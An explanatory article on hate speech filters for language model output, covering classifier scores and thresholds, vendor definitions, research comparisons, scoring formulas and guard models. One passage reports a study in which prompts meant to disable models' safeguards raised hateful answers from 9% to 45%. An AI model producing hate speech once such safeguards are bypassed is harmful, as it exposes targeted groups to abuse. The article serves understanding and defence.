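# Hate speech filters on the output of language models

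## What is a hate speech filter on a language model, and what is it for?

A hate speech filter on a language model is software that checks what the model has written and can block text that attacks a group of people before it reaches the user. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. These models learn from huge quantities of text, much of it from the web, which contains a good deal of abuse. They can therefore write abuse too, whether or not a user asks for it.

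People disagree about what hate speech is, and companies' definitions differ. A working definition is language that attacks or demeans a person or group because of a protected characteristic, such as religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. This is close to the United Nations' wording, which *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used to label text from six language models.

### One answer on its way to the screen

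Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a notice advertising a flat, and the model writes, "Ruritanians need not apply. They are dishonest and never pay on time." Ruritania is fictional, but the notice has the form of hate speech because it demeans people for their nationality.

Before the notice reaches the landlord's screen, the chatbot's software passes it to a classifier, a separate program that has learned from labelled examples to tell hateful text from other text. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. OpenAI's current developer documentation describes such a score as the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in a category. A score of 0.83 therefore means fairly high confidence that the notice is hateful, not that the notice is nastier than one with a score of 0.6.

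Next the software compares the score with a threshold, a number chosen in advance. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter flags the notice, and the landlord sees a message that the chatbot cannot show this answer. With the same text and classifier but a threshold of 0.9, the notice appears on the screen. The word "filter" covers the classifier, the threshold and whatever happens after a flag.

OpenAI's service returns its scores alongside the finished answer and leaves the next step to the deployer, the company or person building a product on someone else's model. OpenAI advises deployers in its documentation to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A deployer might hold the answer back, send it to a human reviewer or just log it.

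An output filter checks the model's answer, while an input filter checks the user's request. Products often run both, and Microsoft's *Content filtering* guide for its Azure service describes separate settings for the two. An input filter would not have helped in the landlord's case, because there was nothing wrong with the request.

Language models often produced "toxic" text before companies trained them not to. Toxic text is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, which is a wider notion than hate speech. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five models by giving them the first halves of sentences from the web and having each model continue every one 25 times. Even when the opening was harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model.

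### Four possible outcomes

A classifier makes mistakes, so a filter's verdict and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The filter flags the text | The filter does not flag the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The text is hate speech** | Correct flag: the filter catches the notice about Ruritanians | False negative: the notice reaches the screen |
| **The text is not hate speech** | False positive: the filter stops a harmless answer | Correct pass: a harmless answer reaches the screen |

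Nearly all the text that a filter checks contains no hate speech. For *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drew texts at random from the traffic of OpenAI's models, and human labellers judged 0.17% of them hateful, about one in 600. Because hate speech is so rare, a filter that only occasionally mistakes harmless text for hate speech may still stop more harmless answers than hateful ones.

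Some false positives are hard to avoid. If the model had replied to the landlord that it would not describe Ruritanians as dishonest, the classifier might have flagged that reply too. OpenAI warns in its documentation that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Companies also accept some false positives on purpose. On its help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, OpenAI tells users of its testing tool that safe text will occasionally get a warning, and that this lowers the risk of missing something harmful. That trade-off might be reasonable for a children's reading app, but it would suit a historian working on wartime propaganda much less well.

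### Cleaning data, training refusals, moderating posts

Developers and platforms have other ways of dealing with hateful text. These are easy to confuse with output filters, partly because several of them can use the same classifier.

Developers clean training data before the model exists, by scoring the documents they have collected and removing the worst, so that the model has less abuse to learn from. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared this with output filtering at DeepMind, using a model that was small even then. Given a harmless opening and 25 tries at continuing it, the untreated model produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time. A model trained on only the mildest 22% of the documents did so 17% of the time. Putting an output filter on the untreated model lowered the figure to 5%. The filter had the model write up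 to four continuations and kept the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. Using both measures together lowered the figure to 1%. An automatic classifier judged the toxicity, so the percentages should be treated as approximate, but human raters also found the treated models less toxic.

Cleaning the training data is also harder to undo. A deployer can change a filter's threshold in a minute, but a developer who has removed too much data must train the model again. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering at Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, warned in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that online abuse disproportionately targets certain groups, so a developer who deletes it may also delete much of what the model could have learned about those groups.

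Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, so that it writes an apology where it might have written an insult. With enough of this training, the landlord's chatbot would never have produced the notice, and the filter would have had nothing to catch. How much gets past refusal training depends on how hard the user tries. Shen and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for statements about 34 groups, with half of the prompts inviting something negative. The models declined 3,178 times out of 11,016. They gave 340 hateful answers out of 3,672 (9%) in their normal state, and 3,301 out of 7,344 (45%) when the researchers added prompts meant to disable their safeguards. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between them shows why a company would want a separate check on the finished text, however the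 user got the model to write it.

Moderation by a social platform or a newspaper starts later, when somebody tries to publish the text. It applies to all posts, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Moderators also have information that an output filter usually lacks, such as who is posting, what the thread is about and whether readers have complained, and they can delete a post a week after it appears. An output filter checks an answer after the model writes it and before the user sees it, with no information about where the user will take the text afterwards. If the landlord's notice gets past the filter and the landlord pastes it into a housing site, it is then up to the site to deal with it.

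### Why companies run them

The worry behind these filters is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent prose for a page or more, but held back the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) gave the risk of "abusive language at scale" as one of the reasons, and listed automated abuse on social media among the uses the company feared. Harassment campaigns already relied on fake accounts and paid teams, and a language model makes them cheaper. Without one, people who want to flood a forum with insults must write them, hire others to write them, or keep posting the same message, which moderators can easily spot. A model can produce thousands of different messages, each fitted to the conversation, for the price of some computing time.

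In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, took GPT-J, a model that anyone could download, and trained it further on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan with a reputation for racism and conspiracy theories. He named the resulting model GPT-4chan and used it to run ten bots that posted on the same board. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the bots made 15,000 posts in 24 hours and 30,000 over two such periods. By Kilcher's own figure, cited in Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, the bots wrote more than 10% of the board's posts that day. This is consistent with the board's usual traffic, which The Next Web puts at about 150,000 posts a day.

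Users of the board noticed the flood of posts and argued about its source. Some suspected government agents. Users eventually identified the bots by their replies with no text, which human users post only to share a picture.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent. Kilcher answered that nobody had named a concrete instance of harm. None of the reports measured what the posts did to their readers, and the board was already full of similar material. The episode is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it clearly shows how much one person can post with a free model, which in this case wrote a tenth of a busy forum's posts for a day.

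An output filter would have changed nothing here, because Kilcher ran the model and didn't want to filter it. He had also shared the model on the hosting site Hugging Face, which withdrew it after more than 1,000 downloads. Filters matter where a company controls the product and wants to keep hate speech out of it. The antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 showed why a company would want that.

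Markov and colleagues, who built OpenAI's filter, give more commercial reasons for filtering than the fear of hate campaigns. The company that provides a model wants assurance that the model will not break the company's own rules. Its customers want to protect their brands, and some, such as schools, have users who need extra care. When OpenAI released the filter, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of Inworld, a firm that used the filter to keep virtual characters suitable for their audiences.

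### From comment sections to chatbots

The first classifiers that researchers used on language models were built for newspaper comment sections. In February 2017 Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Google is now closing it down. Jigsaw's researchers told Fortune (2017) that they hoped to make online comments feel more like a newspaper's letters page. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, human reviewers had labelled hundreds of thousands of comments, and Perspective scored a new comment by its similarity to those they had called toxic. The New York Times tested Perspective as a way to help its moderators sort comments. They were reading about 11,000 comments a day before publication and could open only a tenth of the paper's articles to comments.

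Three years later, Gehman and colleagues had far more machine-written text than people could label, so they scored it with Perspective and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. Perspective's labels matched the researchers' own on 88% of 100 web documents written by people and 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. A year later, Welbl and colleagues pointed out that using Perspective on language model output went beyond both its training data and its intended use. Perspective still became a standard test. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models.

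By November 2021, OpenAI offered developers using GPT-3 a free content filter and banned them from generating hate speech (OpenAI, 2021). The filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and tended to flag harmless text. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Cosmin reported that it had flagged a harmless piece of Romanian. The reply explained that the filter erred on the side of caution, and passed on OpenAI's general advice not to show users anything labelled unsafe.

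The replacement came in August 2022. Markov and colleagues collected training examples for it from the traffic of OpenAI's own models. Public collections of hateful text consist mostly of short posts from sites like Twitter, while the texts in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer. On a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, a version trained only on public data scored 0.42 at recognising hateful text in that traffic. Adding artificial examples raised the score to 0.55, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples from the traffic raised it to 0.84. The finished classifier also beat Perspective on two outside collections of hateful posts, though Perspective remained better at spotting general toxicity in comments, which Jigsaw had designed it to do.

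OpenAI let developers use the classifier for free, at first only on text from its own models. It has since moved to a newer version based on GPT-4o. OpenAI sets the categories that each version looks for. It currently classes an attack on people for their religion or caste as hate, and the same attack on chess players as harassment.

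## What do the filters count as hate speech?

The large vendors each word their definition of hate speech differently. All of them would probably count the landlord's notice about Ruritanians as hate speech. They differ on milder remarks, groups such as migrants and old people, and hateful words that someone quotes to condemn them.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on any of eight grounds. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a single filter for hate, abuse and profanity. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a "Hate and Discrimination" category that covers prejudice as well as hostility. Microsoft calls its category "Hate and Fairness".

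Google describes its hate speech category for the Gemini models in three ways, depending on which service the developer uses. Google's *Safety settings* covers content that "promotes violence or incites hatred". Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for people who build apps, adds content that attacks or demeans. Google's *Safety and content filters*, for cloud customers, has the widest wording of the three, covering "negative or harmful comments targeting identity". In November 2025 Google was still describing the category to some developers as "rude, disrespectful, or profane" content, which would include profanity that targets no one. These are short descriptions for customers, and the same classifier may well be behind all of them, so developers have to test it to find out what it flags.

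Researchers often use the United Nations definition in *Understanding hate speech*, which covers attacks on people, and "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, on the basis of who they are. A recent example is *PersonaHate* (2026), which had eight language models write hate speech about 34 groups to train classifiers. The UN notes that its definition is not a legal one and is broader than the incitement that international law prohibits.

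| | What counts as hate speech | Characteristics named | Threats | Quotation, fiction, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability, caste | Separate category | No exception stated |
| IBM | Expressions of hatred that show intent to hurt, humiliate or insult, or to promote violence or disorder | Race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability, gender; list left open | Same category as insults | No exception stated |
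| Microsoft | Attacks or discriminatory language | Race, ethnicity, nationality, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion, appearance, body size, disability; list left open | Highest of four severity levels | Usually one of the two lowest levels |
| Google (wording for app builders) | Attacking, demeaning, promoting hatred or inciting violence | Race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation, gender identity; list left open | Same category as insults | No exception stated |
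| Mistral | Prejudice, hostility or calls for discrimination | Race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability; list left open | Also covered by a category for violence and threats | No exception stated for hate |
| United Nations | Attacks, or pejorative or discriminatory language | Religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender; list left open | Not graded | No exception stated |

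### Caste, age and migrant status

OpenAI is the only vendor in the table that names caste. The UN's term "descent" arguably covers it, and the other vendors' open-ended lists could include it.

Google names age as a basis for hate speech, but OpenAI doesn't, and Microsoft leaves it off its list too. However, Microsoft's example of medium-severity hate is a remark that old people should not be hired, especially for work with computers. This example is a better guide than the list to what Microsoft wants flagged.

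None of the vendors' filter descriptions mentions migrants. *Special considerations for hate speech*, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), counts migrant or refugee status as an identity factor. Microsoft names immigration in the definition it uses for a separate tool that tests models for hateful output. A deployer who tests a chatbot with that tool and then protects it with Microsoft's filter is therefore working from two slightly different lists of identity factors.

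These omissions matter most where the list is closed, as OpenAI's is. Its filter counts an insult to old people as harassment instead of hate, just as it would an insult to chess players. This makes little difference to a deployer who blocks both categories, but one who blocks only hate will let the insult through.

### One mild remark under three definitions

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Ruritanians are always late." Under the UN definition this is hate speech, though a minor case, because it refers to people's nationality and is pejorative, which the UN explains as "prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning".

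Microsoft's filter would count "Ruritanians are always late" as mildly hateful and let it through. On its detailed scale from 0 to 7, Microsoft puts stereotypes at level 3 and direct insults at level 4. Its example of level 4 is a sentence calling everyone in a group ugly. Levels 2 and 3 are graded "Low", and levels 4 and 5 "Medium". By default the filter blocks hate graded Medium or higher, so it would block "All Ruritanians are ugly".

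Under the wording in Google's *Safety settings*, the remark isn't hate speech at all, because it neither promotes violence nor incites hatred.

These verdicts are based on the definitions, and a classifier may have learned something else. OpenAI's definition, for example, seems to exclude the remark, since calling people unpunctual hardly expresses hate. But to train an earlier version of its classifier, OpenAI generated sentences calling various subjects selfish, foolish or narrow-minded. It treated the sentences about demographic groups as hateful and those about objects, such as a black blanket, as safe. A classifier trained this way might well flag a remark about lateness.

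IBM's definition depends on intent, and an intent to insult is enough. This test is hard to apply to a language model, which has no obvious intent to insult anyone, so in practice the classifier has to judge the text by how it reads. IBM has a second filter with a category for "social bias", meaning prejudiced statements about identity, which would fit the remark better, but customers can apply that filter only to the user's input, not to the model's output.

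The vendors also treat threats differently, which limits what a deployer can choose to block. OpenAI returns a separate score for hateful content that includes violence or serious harm. The maker of a satirical game could filter on that score alone and let through crude jokes about nationalities. Microsoft's customers can do something similar by blocking only the highest severity level. IBM's filter has one threshold for insults, threats and swearing. The texts that a higher threshold lets through are not necessarily milder, because IBM's score, like OpenAI's, does not measure severity.

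### Quotation, fiction and answers to hatred

A chatbot can have good reasons to write hateful words. For example, a student may ask what a propaganda poster said, or a novelist may need a bigoted character. Microsoft covers such cases in the most detail. It rates hate-related terms in history, education or science as Safe. It rates slurs in a dictionary or direct quotation as Low, along with limited hate speech in a film script or novel. The default setting allows both Safe and Low content.

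If a cautious deployer, such as a school, starts blocking at Low, the filter would catch the stereotype about Ruritanians, but also the quotation and the novelist's villain. It might also catch a defence of Ruritanians, because Microsoft puts "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups at Low, alongside prejudice. But Microsoft's example of a Safe text is also a defence, a sentence objecting to police violence against Black people, so it is hard to tell which defences a filter set to Low would block.

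OpenAI, IBM and Mistral state no exception for quoted or fictional hate speech. Mistral probably left it out deliberately, since it exempts educational material in its sexual category. Their classifiers may still have learned to distinguish a history lesson that quotes hate speech from hate speech itself, but a deployer has no written rule to cite if they fail to.

The UN definition excludes remarks about states, their symbols and officials, religious leaders, and "tenets of faith", an exception that none of the vendors' descriptions includes. Under the UN definition, a chatbot can therefore call Ruritania's government corrupt or its state religion absurd without writing hate speech.

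### What a change of wording does

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested whether the wording of a definition affects how a classifier labels text. They broke 20 definitions from research, social platforms, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. Four of these make up a basic definition: some form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic the target group shares. Without that link, the text is merely offensive, as when somebody calls a politician stupid. The optional elements include a list of characteristics, a description of the harm hate speech can do, a note that hate speech can be implicit, and a list of exceptions.

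Three small language models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, then sorted texts into hateful and not hateful, using definitions of hate speech that varied between requests. The texts came from HateCheck (artificial test sentences), Learning from the Worst (deliberately difficult examples) and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media comments). Each dataset supplied 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful. Macro-F1, the score used, gives equal weight to the hateful and harmless categories, and a model that makes no mistakes gets 100. The results on HateCheck were as follows.

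| Model | No definition | Lowest score with a definition | Highest score with a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 84.8 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 73.9 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 74.4 | 76.3 |

Every definition improved Flan-T5-XL's performance and worsened Llama-3's, at least on this dataset. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had already seen HateCheck during training, which would explain its high score without a definition. Mistral 7B's performance depended on which elements the definition included. It did best with a list of characteristics, the possible harm and the note on implicit hate speech, and worst when the exceptions replaced that note.

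The definitions also changed which mistakes the models made. With a definition, Llama-3 made fewer false negatives but more false positives. Mistral 7B tended to miss hate speech, and a definition mainly reduced its false positives. Compared with no definition, a definition with exceptions lowered Mistral 7B's error rate on harmless texts that look hateful from 35% to 23%, but raised its error rate on disguised or indirect hate speech from about 20% to 29%.

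The models misclassified counter-speech (speech that answers or condemns hatred) under every definition. They did worst on sentences that quote a hateful statement and call it bigoted. Llama-3, the best of the three models, got 94% of these wrong.

Even the choice of synonyms affected the scores. The definition that came with the social media comments contains the same four elements as the basic definition, in different words. Llama-3 scored 74.2 on those comments with the definition that came with them and 70.7 with the basic one.

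The labels stayed the same while the definitions changed, so a model could lose points for correctly applying an unusual definition. The models are also small and old, and larger ones may be more consistent. The result applies most directly to policy-reading classifiers, which receive the written rule along with each text. The definition affects other classifiers earlier, when people use it to label the training examples.

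### Seven systems, the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on 1,336,750 artificial sentences about 125 groups. Three of the systems, OpenAI's and Mistral's classifiers and Perspective, were built for moderation. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, were general language models. They received a standard request to rate hate speech but no definition of it. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to action. The sentences used the same phrases for every group, so any difference between groups came from the system rather than the phrases.

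Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.94 for Mistral's classifier to 0.51 for Perspective. This gap somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the systems' scores don't mean the same thing. Perspective, for instance, rates toxicity rather than hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's classifier flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 triggers a flag from OpenAI's classifier but not from Mistral's.

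Comparing groups within a single system avoids this difficulty. OpenAI's classifier gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81, and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.42. One would expect this gap, since OpenAI protects religion but not political outlook. Mistral's classifier scored the two groups almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.94, even though Mistral's definition of hate speech also refers to protected characteristics.

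Averaged over all seven systems, scores were highest for sexual orientation (0.82) and race (0.79), lower for migration (0.69) and age (0.60), and lowest for interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). This order roughly follows how often written definitions mention these characteristics. The systems disagreed widely about most groups. For 98 of the 125, the standard deviation of their scores (a measure of spread around the average) was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

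The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences. Most scored them below 0.02, but Mistral's classifier gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan. OpenAI's gave these sentences 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false positives. Under Microsoft's rules, however, glorifying the Klan outside a historical, educational or artistic setting is hate of the highest severity, so a high score for praise of its members could be correct. A filter's error rate therefore depends on the definition of hate speech used to calculate it.

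The systems disagreed just as much about praise that refers to a group by a slur. When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the sentences scores from 0.86 to 1.00, and OpenAI's classifier gave them 0.02 to 0.14.

The sentences were all in English and much cruder than most real hate speech. Several of the systems are also now out of date. For example, Mistral replaced its classifier in 2026. The exact numbers will have changed, but the vendors are less likely to have come to agree, because their definitions still differ widely.

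### Why labellers disagree

The people who label a classifier's training examples also disagree with one another. One labeller may read "Ruritanians are always late" as a joke that Ruritanians tell about themselves, while another may have been turned down for a job because of the stereotype. The sentence alone doesn't show who is speaking or to whom. A written definition doesn't end the disagreement, because people still have to decide what counts as demeaning. As Melis and colleagues note, even the idea of a protected group varies with culture, law and people's sensitivities. Some labellers are also stricter than others.

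Dataset builders commonly settle such cases by majority vote. If three of five labellers call the remark harmless and two call it hateful, the dataset records it as harmless. A text that all five call harmless gets the same label, so the classifier learns to treat the two alike. The label also doesn't show who disagreed. If the two were the only Ruritanians on the panel, the majority has outvoted the people best placed to judge the remark, and this will usually happen in a country where Ruritanians are a minority. Researchers often can't check for this afterwards. None of the datasets in *Hate Personified* (2024) came with labels for separate demographic groups, so the study had to compare its results with the majority label.

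One remedy is to publish every vote, with some information about the labellers, and train the classifier to predict how the votes split. The target for the remark would then be 0.4 instead of 0. A filter would still need a threshold, but the deployer would choose how much objection is enough to block a text. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset instead uses Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing. It estimates both how strict each labeller is and how hateful each text is, so a "hateful" label counts for less when it comes from a strict labeller than from a lenient one.

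Röttger and colleagues argued in 2021 that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want labellers to apply one rule consistently or to give their own views of what is hateful. When labellers are applying one rule, disagreement is a sign that the rule is vague or that somebody has misread it, and the builders should fix that. Disagreement should stay in the data if the aim is to learn what different people find hateful. A vendor enforcing its own policy mostly needs the first kind of labelling, though it would still be useful to know where the policy differs from the views of the people it is meant to protect.

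Having a language model stand in for the labellers would be cheaper. *Hate Personified* tested a version of this by telling models that a person from a certain group had judged a text hateful, or not hateful, and then asking whether it was. GPT-3.5 was more likely to answer "hateful" when the person said to have found the text hateful was non-binary than when that person was a man. Flan-T5-XXL's answers depended more on the stated judgement than on the person's group. When told that somebody had judged the texts not hateful, it classified most of them as not hateful, although half were hateful. The study advises against relying on language models as a substitute for labellers from the groups concerned.

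## How does the classifier score a piece of text?

Companies and researchers use four kinds of classifier: word lists, encoder models, guard models and policy-reading classifiers. A word list only checks for particular words. The other three use language models, usually of increasing size, to assess the whole text.

### Word lists

A word list is a file of slurs and swear words. The filter compares every word of the answer with the list and returns 1 if it finds a match and 0 if it doesn't. This method needs no training and is almost instant, and anyone can see why the filter flagged an answer.

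A word list misses hatred expressed without any of the listed words. It would let through the landlord's notice about Ruritanians, which contains no slur, but would flag a dictionary entry that explains one. Exact matching also misses misspelled slurs.

Word lists are still useful for making training data. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) describes how IBM used them to build classifiers for languages other than English. The researchers labelled any sentence with a listed word as harmful and any other sentence as harmless, and trained a classifier partly on these labels. They then used the classifier to find likely harmful sentences among hundreds of millions, and people removed the false positives. People checked only the high-scoring sentences, so hate speech without a listed word could keep its "harmless" label.

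### Encoder models

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into numbers instead of continuing it. Two well-known encoders are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released a year later. Both first learned from ordinary text by filling in missing words. Developers turn an encoder into a hate speech detector by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples.

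IBM's filter splits the answer into sentences and scores each one with an encoder. If the classifier processes each sentence alone, as IBM's description suggests, it could misjudge the landlord's notice, which names the group in "Ruritanians need not apply" but insults it only in "They are dishonest and never pay on time." The classifier might still flag one of these sentences, but it could not use one to interpret the other.

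The encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adjusts every vector based on the others, so "bad" ends up with different numbers in "not bad at all" and "bad people". IBM's small English version has four layers and 576 numbers in each vector. The encoder also adds a marker at the start of the sentence, and after the last layer the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole sentence.

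The classifier multiplies each number in that vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is the logit:

logit = (w₁ × h₁) + (w₂ × h₂) + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the vector, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is the constant. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the classifier converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

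score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The letter e stands for a fixed number, about 2.718. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a higher logit gives a higher score.

Suppose the vector for the landlord's notice had only three numbers, 0.9, −0.4 and 1.5. If the weights were 1.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the constant were −0.5, the logit would be 1.08 − 0.20 + 1.20 − 0.50 = 1.58. Since e^(−1.58) is about 0.206, the score would be 1 / 1.206, or 0.83.

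Tillmann and colleagues give real scores for four sentences. Running the sigmoid backwards gives the logits behind them.

| Sentence | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Those people are very nice indeed. | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
| Those people are very bad indeed. | 0.3588 | −0.6 |
| Those people are shamelessly bad indeed. | 0.6120 | 0.5 |
| The same sentence with a swear word instead of "shamelessly" | 0.9836 | 4.1 |

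With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would flag the last two. Changing "very" to "shamelessly" raises the logit by about 1, while changing it to a swear word raises it by nearly 5. That is reasonable for a filter that covers profanity as well as hate, but a high score may therefore reflect swearing rather than hostility to a group.

IBM's classifier computes two logits, one for "harmful" and one for "harmless", and the softmax function turns them into two scores that add up to 1. With two labels, this gives the same result as applying the sigmoid to the difference between the logits.

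Classifiers that cover several categories need a score for each. OpenAI's 2022 classifier, which Markov and colleagues built on a small GPT model instead of an encoder, has a separate scoring network for each of its eight categories, so a text can score highly for both hate and violence. GLiGuard, an encoder from Fastino Labs, receives the names of the categories together with the text and computes a logit for each name (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, *GLiGuard*, 2026). A deployer can drop categories from the list without retraining the model.

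### How training sets the weights

Training starts with a labelled text, for which the label y is 1 if people judged it hateful and 0 if they didn't. The classifier gives the text a score p, and a formula called cross-entropy loss measures how far the score is from the label:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The landlord's notice has a score of 0.83. If its label is "hateful", the loss is −ln(0.83), or 0.19. If the label is "harmless", the loss is −ln(0.17), or 1.77. Training changes the weights, including those inside the encoder, to reduce the average loss over thousands of examples. Each example pushes its own logit up or down in proportion to y − p. For the notice, the push is +0.17 with the "hateful" label and −0.83 with the "harmless" one, so a confident mistake has much more influence than a score that was nearly right.

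Cross-entropy also works when the label records a split vote. With a label of 0.4, the loss is smallest when the score is 0.4. Classifiers can still be too confident, though. Zaratiana and colleagues saw this in early experiments and added a term to the loss to discourage extreme scores.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard was an early and influential one. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) made it by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled requests and answers.

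Llama Guard receives the conversation, a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, and the required format of the verdict. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the categories that the text violates.

Short answers are easier to score correctly when the classifier's input includes the conversation. If a user asks whether Ruritanians are dishonest and the chatbot replies, "Yes, all of them", the reply contains nothing hateful by itself. Llama Guard can take the question into account, unlike a classifier that processes single sentences.

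A deployer can get a score to compare with a threshold even when the classifier is a language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a token, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score. Under the usual rule, which *TWGuard* (2026) describes, if the model writes "unsafe" with a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.7. If it writes "safe" with a probability of 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

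Google's guard model answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text breaks a rule. *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives a formula for its score:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities of the two tokens. If they are 0.60 and 0.15, the remaining 0.25 is spread over all the other tokens. Google's tests set T to 1 and α to 0, which gives a score of 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. Raising either setting moves the score closer to 0.5. Raising T to 2 would lower it to 0.67, and raising α to 0.1 instead would lower it to 0.74. With Google's test settings, the formula is equivalent to applying the sigmoid to the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. The last step is therefore the same as in IBM's encoder, but a much larger network produces the logits.

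The rule in ShieldGemma's standard question covers the same eight protected characteristics as OpenAI's definition of hate. Google's fuller policy for the model adds age and veteran status, so a deployer who wants to catch insults to old people should check which wording the software uses.

Later guard models use other forms of output. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for texts that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million labelled requests and answers. The model in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a risk score from 0 to 100 as part of its answer, so the deployer doesn't need access to token probabilities.

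*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reverses the calculation. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, does not estimate how likely the label "unsafe" is, given the answer. It hides the answer and estimates how likely that exact answer would be under each label:

score = ln P(answer, given the request and "unsafe") − ln P(answer, given the request and "safe")

A positive score means that the label "unsafe" explains the answer better, and the filter flags it.

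### Policy-reading classifiers

A policy-reading classifier is a guard model that works directly from the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented one that anyone can download, in two sizes with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, with instructions, definitions, a description of what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. A school could write that remarks about old people count as hate speech and that quotations in a history lesson don't. This would fill two of the gaps in OpenAI's own definition, and the school could change the policy the next day without retraining the model.

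The verdict might be just a 1 or 0, or it might include the rule and a short reason. A deployer can also ask for a confidence level, such as "high", but that isn't a probability. To make the filter stricter, the deployer normally rewrites the policy instead of moving a threshold.

The idea goes back to Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues sometimes removed a category from the list during training and relabelled texts that violated only that category as safe, which taught the model to apply the list it was given. DynaGuard, a newer model whose instructions appear in *SafePyramid* (2026), receives numbered rules and answers PASS or FAIL. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026), also newer, has to check the text against each policy separately.

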